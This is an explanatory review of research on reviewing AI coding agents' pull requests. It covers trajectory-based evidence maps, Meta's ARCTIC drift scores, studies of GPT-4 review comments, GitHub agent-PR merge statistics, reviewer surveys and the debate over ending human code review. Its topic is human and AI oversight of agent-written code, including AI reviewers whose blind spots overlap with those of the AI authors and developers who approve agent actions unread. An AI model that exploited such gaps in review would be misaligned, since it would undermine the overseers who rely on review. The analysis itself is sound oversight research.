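The reviewing agent makes an evidence-linked map by reading the trajectory before the code and listing facts and questions, each linked to the event it came from. For the most important questions, it also names a place in the code, an example that might break it and a check to run. It then runs up to ten of these checks and separately looks for problems in the code.

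The full trajectory helped much less, and recall fell slightly on code that GPT-5.6 Sol had written. Reviewers opened only about 10% of the trajectory text. Recall was higher with the map than with the diff and repository alone in all six combinations. In total, reviewers made only about 2.5% more comments with the map but matched 34% more reference comments, so the higher recall was not due to more commenting.

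Some of the improvement may come from seeing the task description rather than the record of the agent's work. Reviewers in the first row did not receive the task description, while all the others could read it in the trajectory or in material derived from it. No group received only the diff, repository and task description, which is what many human reviewers have.

The gap of about 4.5 points between the full trajectory and the map can't be due to the request, since both included it. But the map also made reviewers do more work. The median review took 3.2 to 7.1 minutes and cost $1.13 to $2.06, compared with 1.9 to 2.4 minutes and $0.36 to $0.56 without the trajectory. Reviewers given only the request and the agent's messages achieved most of the map's gain for $0.45 to $0.60.

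The reference comments are imperfect too, because code can differ from the official solution without being wrong. Luo and colleagues tested their method on 100 human-reviewed pull requests, and it recovered 81% of the human comments on average. In that test, however, the model compared each change with the version merged after review, which often contained the corrections the reviewers had asked for. An independently written solution is a less reliable guide to what is wrong. The researchers also did not measure how many of the reviewers' comments were false alarms.

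Recall of the 51 reference comments that explained why an implementation had failed the task's hidden tests rose from 22.9% without the trajectory to 40.4% with the map. This is the most convincing result, despite the small sample, because these problems were known to have caused test failures.

The map may also have distracted reviewers from other problems. In one combination, reviewers raised 71 of the reference comments both with and without the map, 58 only with it and 28 only without it. Two reviews without a trajectory would also differ somewhat, so the map may not have caused all 28 omissions. But a list of questions taken from the agent's own account can easily omit risks that the agent never considered.

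A person is even less likely than an AI reviewer to read a long trajectory in full. A short list of the agent's untested assumptions, each with a link to the relevant code, might be more practical, but this experiment can't show whether it would help people find flaws.

### Comparing the request with the result at Meta

Meta has given its developers something similar. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, describe ARCTIC, which summarises what the developer wanted, estimates how far the agent's code departs from it and points out the parts that most need checking. It works in four steps:

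1. An AI model infers the developer's intent from their conversation with the agent, the title and summary of the change, and any plans or linked documents. It does not see the code change.
2. A second AI process translates the diff back into words, as a numbered list of what the code changes do. It does not see the conversation or the summary.
3. A model compares the two and gives a drift score from 0, for perfect alignment, to 100. Unmet requests and harmful additions that nobody asked for raise the score.
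4. A separate component, Spotlight, looks for regions with possible problems, discards those that fail a second check and displays the most serious few.

The first step excludes the code and the second excludes the conversation, so neither account can be a copy of the other. In the free-shipping example, the comparison would reveal the boundary mistake if the second step produced "orders above 50 euros ship free", but not if it produced "large orders ship free". The discount flaw would be harder to detect because the diff doesn't show how `subtotal` is defined.

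In a test on 118 changes, the drift score matched a human rating on a five-category scale in 64% of cases, and most errors were off by only one category. The model recognised the two extremes most easily, but it correctly identified only about 35% of the changes in each of the categories that people had rated as moderate and significant drift.

Spotlight correctly flagged 58% of 208 changes with a known problem, compared with 24% for Meta's existing AI reviewer, which the researchers describe as a 2.4-fold improvement. If the reported scores are simple shares of changes judged correctly, Spotlight also wrongly flagged about 38% of the 90 clean changes, compared with about 5% for the older reviewer. On that reading, Spotlight flagged changes more readily but was no better at telling problematic changes from clean ones. Its d′, a measure of that ability, was about 0.5, compared with about 0.9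 for the older reviewer.

The newer reviewer was better at locating defects. One of its top five findings matched the location of a real defect in 9.8% of the problematic changes, compared with 3.0% for the older reviewer. Even so, a developer who read only the highlighted regions would not have been shown the defect in about nine out of ten problematic changes.

To see whether drift scores influence developers, Maddila and colleagues compared successive versions of 193 changes. Drift fell by 11.8 points on average. It fell by 5.8 points more in the 94 changes whose developers could see the score than in the 99 whose developers could not. The evidence for this difference is weak. The reported p-value of 0.026 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.05. Developers also chose whether to use the interface that displayed the score, so those who saw it may have been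 more careful anyway. A lower drift score means that the code matches the inferred request better, not necessarily that it has fewer bugs.

The study included only changes whose first version scored above 25. Some of those scores were probably too high by chance and would have fallen on a second measurement even if the code had stayed the same. This could explain part of the overall 11.8-point fall, although it should affect both groups about equally.

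Meta also uses these signals to let some authors approve their own changes without a colleague reviewing them first. By late spring 2026, 124 authors a week were viewing the self-review page and 78 were completing the self-review. Authors completed it for 37% of eligible changes, and 76% of the changes they approved were merged by the faster route. Developers gave the intent summaries a thumbs-up in 101 of 112 ratings.

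The researchers report that nobody has attributed a defect to a self-reviewed change since the launch. That depends on someone tracing a defect back to a particular change, so it doesn't show that the changes had no defects. Developers later reverted, or undid, 0.33% of self-reviewed changes and 0.17% of standard ones. People revert changes for reasons other than bugs, and readers can't tell whether the difference is more than chance without the number of self-reviewed changes. Still, a revert rate nearly twice as high is a reason to doubt the paper's conclusion that developers can review their own AI-generated changes "without sacrificing quality".

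### Starting from an AI's review comments

Showing people a finished AI review affects where they look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 professional developers to review small Java and Python programs containing planted issues, from duplicated code to logic bugs such as a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of 16. The researchers assigned each developer three different programs. One had no comments, one had comments by GPT-4, and the third had comments that identified every planted issue. The researchers wrote this last set themselves but presented it as AI-generated. Eighteen developers completed all three reviews, and each column of the table covers 24 reviews.

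| | No comments supplied | GPT-4's comments | Comments on every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported per review, mean | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time, mean | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence out of 5, mean | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

With GPT-4's comments, developers reported more issues but found no more of the planted issues. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, other issues that people found on their own averaged 1.8, and others from GPT-4 averaged 1.6. The extra findings were therefore mostly minor, although the raters agreed only modestly.

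GPT-4's comments covered 42% of the planted issues on average, and the reviewers added few others. If the reviewers had independently found half of the planted issues, the combined reviews would have covered about 71%. Part of the gap is probably because people and AI tend to find the same easy issues, but the reviewers also focused on the lines that GPT-4 had commented on. Reviews that started without AI comments varied much more in the lines they covered.

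The experiment was too small to rule out a substantial effect of GPT-4's comments on finding planted issues. The estimated odds of finding one were the same with and without the comments, but the 95% interval runs from about half the odds to twice the odds. If reviewers had a 50% chance of finding an issue without the comments, their chance with them could be between 33% and 66%. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant either. Still, even a complete and correct list of the planted issues did not make reviews noticeably faster, probably because reviewers had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

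Review tools have improved since GPT-4, but they can still miss most defects even when their comments are useful. In *CR-Bench-v2*, 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. A reviewer who sees many sensible comments might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the tool has covered the important problems.

The topics of AI comments may add to this. At Meta, 30.8% of a sample of AI comments concerned best practices, compared with 7.2% of human comments, and only 2.0% concerned security, compared with 19.1% of human comments. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Maddila and colleagues included human comments only if they had led to a code change, but included AI comments whether or not anyone had acted on them.

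In an experiment by Spadini and colleagues, cited by Tufano and colleagues, 85 people reviewed code with or without comments already on it. The comments helped people find specific kinds of bugs that they would otherwise have overlooked, so existing comments don't always narrow a reviewer's attention. A comment about a missing check for empty values, for instance, might remind the reviewer to look for other missing checks. An AI comment may therefore help more when the reviewer treats it as an example of what to look for than when they take it as a sign that someone has already looked.

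Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code before seeing the AI's comments. Their results support this order, although they did not test it. It would not save time, but the two reviews would be more independent and so more likely to find different flaws. A tool could enforce the order by hiding the AI's comments until the reviewer has submitted their own. The team could then count how often the AI found a real defect that the person had missed, to help decide whether its comments are worth the time they take to read.

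## How agent-written pull requests are reviewed in practice

A clearer diff, a better test report or a map of the project helps only if someone has time to read it. Coding agents reduce the effort needed to produce code, but they don't give reviewers more time. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues describe an implicit social contract in which contributors make their changes reviewable and reviewers give them scarce attention in return. An agent's pull request can break this contract even if its code is correct, because when a change is sprawling and nobody can explain it, the reviewer has to do the explaining and checking that the author skipped.

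*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a study of one software company, reports that the average developer changed about 5,200 lines a month in early 2025 and about 12,500 in April 2026. If one colleague read every line at a fairly careful 200 lines an hour, and everyone shared the work equally, each developer's review time would have risen from about 6 hours a week to more than 14. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at a different, larger company, where the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review.

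### Agent pull requests on GitHub

Much of the research on agents' pull requests in everyday projects uses AIDev, a public dataset introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). The dataset records more than 930,000 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) in about 116,000 GitHub repositories. Most studies use a curated subset that includes review records and covers 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars.

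The subset ends in July 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. Its pull requests are also very unevenly distributed. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) reports that 404 of the repositories, or one in seven, received 83% of the pull requests. Any percentage calculated over the whole subset therefore mostly describes those repositories.

In this subset, 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no recorded review, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. Another 22.7% have reviews only from AI agents, and the remaining 15.9% have visible human participation. In repositories where the researchers could compare the two, people visibly took part in 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of human ones. The share for agents is about 10% in the other repositories, so the low overall figure depends a lot on which projects use agents heavily and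 doesn't show that people neglect agents' code in particular. People can also read a change and approve it without leaving a comment, which the researchers count as no review.

People comment differently on agents' pull requests than on those written by humans. In the repositories with both kinds, 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Someone may give such an instruction after reading the whole change or after only glancing at an error message, so counting comments exaggerates how much evaluation took place.

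*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests merged without review has fallen steadily since about May 2025. In the median project, that share was close to zero every month for both agents and people. A minority of projects that often skip review can therefore make the practice look more common than it is in a typical project.

### Merges within six minutes

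In the curated subset, Russo found that 57.7% of the agents' merged pull requests were merged within six minutes of opening. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would get through 20 lines in that time. Merged pull requests that had received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge.

Some of the fast merges probably followed a careful reading of the code. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the account of the developer who launched them, and that developer may have inspected the code before the pull request was opened. Copilot and Devin use their own accounts. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that projects took a median of less than an hour to decide on Codex's pull requests, compared with 13 hours for Copilot's and 9 hours for Devin's. Projects merged 83% of Codex's pull requests but only 43% of Copilot's.

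This pattern would make sense if Codex's users mostly opened pull requests for work they had already checked, or if they merged the code without looking at it. The records don't show which explanation is right. In the same repositories, agents' pull requests were about three times as likely as human ones to be merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment. This is somewhat concerning because a person who quickly merges an agent's code may never have read it, unlike someone merging code they wrote.

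How long an agent's pull request waits also depends heavily on the repository. Differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in waiting time, even after Russo controlled for the agent, the change and the repository's observable characteristics. Handling times also varied more between repositories for agents' pull requests than for human ones. The average merge time for Codex or Copilot therefore partly reflects the projects that use it.

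### Large changes and rejection

Nachuma and Zibran found that agents' larger pull requests in the curated subset were less likely to be merged, even after accounting for the agent and for whether the change had received a review. Having at least one review was the strongest predictor of a merge, while changing test files had no significant association with the outcome.

Reviewers can reject a change without finding anything wrong with it, so a high rejection rate for large changes doesn't show that reviewers find more flaws in them. It would be surprising if they did, since AI reviewers become less likely to catch a given bug as a change grows, and the same is probably true of people. For example, if a maintainer receives 40 large pull requests, half of them faulty, and closes every second one because they are too long to read, this removes ten faulty changes and ten correct ones on average.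 The maintainer would look strict about large changes in the records, but the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both 50%, so d′, which measures how well a reviewer distinguishes faulty changes from correct ones, is zero.

Such caution may still be reasonable, because closing a pull request takes seconds and the author can resubmit it in smaller parts. Large changes may also contain more flaws in total and so deserve more rejections. Merge rates alone can't show how many rejections come from caution and how many from flaws.

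The reasons that people give suggest that many rejections have little to do with defects. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read the records of 353 rejected pull requests from agents:

| Apparent reason for rejection | Share |
|---|---|
| Clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer reporting that the code did not work | 35.7% |
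| Other circumstances, such as a duplicate or abandoned change | 31.2% |
| No visible reason | 33.1% |

In some of the unexplained rejections, the reviewer may have noticed a bug and closed the pull request without comment. In a smaller sample, Nachuma and Zibran attributed 10 of 30 unsuccessful pull requests mainly to disagreements about design, 7 to incomplete solutions and only 2 to incorrect code or failing checks.

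Visible corrections were uncommon in merged pull requests. Peralta and colleagues examined 364 of them and found that reviewers had given feedback that led to revisions, or added their own commits, in 15.4%. These corrections commonly concerned missing tests, the configuration of automatic checks or project conventions, not the main behaviour of the code.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

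*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* uses one company's records to study what happens to review when the amount of code rises quickly. It covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study period, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes.

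| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Reviewers handled most of the extra work by approving more changes without comment. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

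People reviewed AI-labelled changes no less often than other changes by the same author in the same month. Human scrutiny declined for AI-labelled and other changes alike. AI-labelled changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge and received about 9% more human comments, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision.

Careful review also became slower. Before volume rose, nine in ten pull requests with a written human review were finished within about 63 hours of the first commit. The time needed to finish nine in ten peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company as a whole recovered its speed because fewer changes went through written human review.

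The researchers looked for signs that more bugs were getting through. Both bug fixes and new features were more likely after AI-labelled changes. The difference between the two increases was 0.3 percentage points after seven days and 0.6 after fourteen, and either difference could easily be due to chance. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, which seems fair, but their test could miss a moderate drop.

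About 45% of pull requests were followed within a week by a bug fix from the same author in the same repository, so a few more fixes would be hard to notice. The reported p-value for the seven-day difference implies a margin of error of about two percentage points. The test also leaves out fixes by colleagues and bugs that took longer to appear. More importantly, it compares AI-labelled changes with other changes from the same months, when both were getting less human attention. If the reduced attention let more bugs through in both groups equally, the comparison would show no difference.

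### Reviewers' experience at a large software company

To learn what had changed for reviewers, Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a multinational software company, mostly people with heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. The researchers don't name the company, but three of the four work at Microsoft. About 9% of the people they invited responded, and those with complaints about review may have been more likely to respond. The last two columns come from people who had also reviewed code before AI-assisted authoring.

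| Problem during review | Occurs at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often than before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| No evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
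| The author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

More respondents said that descriptions had improved than said they had got worse, but respondents also met authors who couldn't explain their changes more often. This pattern would arise if agents were writing fluent descriptions of code their users don't understand. A complete description may therefore be a weaker sign than before that someone has thought the change through.

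One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed this only after merging the fix. Interviewees said changes like this often pass their tests and look right to anyone who doesn't know that part of the product well. Another interviewee said impatient authors want approval without a review.

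Most respondents (71%) said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. This division of labour is sensible if AI reviewers reliably catch small mistakes, but 54% said AI comments missed at least one important issue at least half the time. In the free-shipping example, a reviewer who thought only about the design would probably approve the change and miss that `> 50` should be `>= 50`.

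Most respondents (82%) had used AI for reviewing. In the part of the survey about AI review, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. But people who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

When respondents chose the two most helpful measures they had used or seen, 27% chose having authors review their own changes before submission, 26% chose giving reviewers more context on the author's intent, and 11% chose blocking pull requests above a certain size. The last figure is low mainly because few respondents had used or seen size limits. About 60% of those who had put them in their top two, nearly the same share as for self-review among people who had used or seen it. These are opinions, and the researchers did not measure whether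 any of these steps led reviewers to catch more flaws.

### What reviewers say they need

Reviewers say they want different evidence for AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests:

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour are usually enough for approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
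| Being able to reason through all critical cases is usually enough | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would run or inspect the tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Would block the change if part of it remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Together, the first and third rows suggest that respondents examine an agent's tests rather than accept them as proof. This is sensible, because agents' tests often share the mistakes in their code. However, half of the respondents gave the same answer for human and agent authors when asked what was enough for approval.

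Respondents also wanted to know how a change fits into the project. Among the 158 who explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve, missing project context was the most common theme (40.5%). Respondents also ranked eight review activities by how much time each took. Inspecting the surrounding code and running the program ranked higher for AI-written changes than for human-written ones, while understanding the intent from the description ranked lower.

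People may not behave as strictly as these answers suggest. Nearly two-thirds of respondents said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human ones, but the experiment by Singh and colleagues did not show that labelling a revision as AI-written affected whether people accepted it. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers of agents' pull requests approved more of them over time. The many six-minute merges also seem too quick for reviewers to have reasoned through every critical case.

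Part of the gap probably exists because the studies cover different people. Rahman and colleagues recruited some respondents from developers who had left review comments in popular projects, and who may be unusually careful. Many of the fastest merges may have come from developers accepting the work of agents they had launched themselves. The survey also asked about a typical decision, and reviewers may decide differently at the end of a day with twenty pull requests.

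In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, which may ask permission to run a command or read a file. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the diff, so a later reviewer would need the agent's trajectory to find out.

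### Whether people should still inspect code

Some developers have concluded that people should stop reviewing code. *The End of Code Review* argues this in general terms, and the company StrongDM has put it into practice. Its instructions to agents, quoted by Newman and colleagues, state that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." But guidelines from OWASP, a software security organisation, and Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, require human review of every pull request, both for security and so that someone takes responsibility.

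A serious argument for ending human inspection is that a good AI review might well catch more bugs than hurried human approvals do. Much human inspection already consists of silent approvals, and the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* left most silent defects uncorrected. The best AI reviewer in the factory benchmark found most of the bugs that people had discovered only after merging. The study and the benchmark used different defects, so these results don't show that AI reviewers are better.

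The main reply on detection is that AI authors and AI reviewers may share blind spots. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 60 of 100 flaws. The number that remain after a second review depends on how much the two reviewers' misses overlap:

| Second reviewer | Flaws remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| An equally good AI that misses the same flaws | 40 |
| A person who finds 40% of what the first reviewer missed | 24 |
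| An equally good AI whose misses are unrelated to the first one's | 16 |

After one AI has reviewed a pull request, a mediocre human reviewer can catch more of the remaining bugs than a second excellent AI, or fewer, depending on how much each one's misses overlap with the first AI's. The factory benchmark gives some evidence that people and AI are good at catching different kinds of bugs, but showing people the AI's comments first could lead them to miss more of the bugs the AI misses.

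*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* collected 248,641 agent-written pull requests that had received at least one AI review. The median time to the first AI review was 1.2 minutes when the author and reviewer were different products and 4.7 minutes when they were the same product. The study didn't measure how many flaws the reviewers missed, so it can't show whether choosing a reviewer from a different company reduces shared blind spots.

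The second reply concerns accountability. Newman and colleagues cite a finding by Alami and colleagues that AI review weakens the shared responsibility that peer review creates, partly because the relationship is no longer reciprocal. Many open-source projects also seem to want a person involved. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement.

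This is a good argument for naming a responsible person, but it doesn't establish how much of the code that person must read. Someone can take responsibility for a change after checking only its design and tests, and Meta already lets some authors approve their own changes with the help of ARCTIC. An approval without comments satisfies a rule that requires human review, even if nobody has looked at the code.

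People also learn from reading code. One interviewee in the study by Newman and colleagues hesitated to let an agent take over reviewing because review was their main way of knowing what was happening in the product. Survey respondents were divided on whether review had become less useful for understanding the codebase (43% agreed and 38% disagreed), but 62% said it felt less like an opportunity for mentoring. This matters even if people check only design and intent, because they need to know the system to judge its design.

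This evidence doesn't seem to justify either banning human review or requiring it for every change. When reviewers have too little time, requiring them to review everything mostly produces more silent approvals. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* recommends that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review and keep track of the code that people no longer read. Each week, a company could also pick a few AI-approved changes at random and have someone review them with enough time and without seeing the AI's comments. The flaws that person finds would give a minimum estimate of what the AI reviewer misses in the company's own code, and show which kinds of change still need a human reader.
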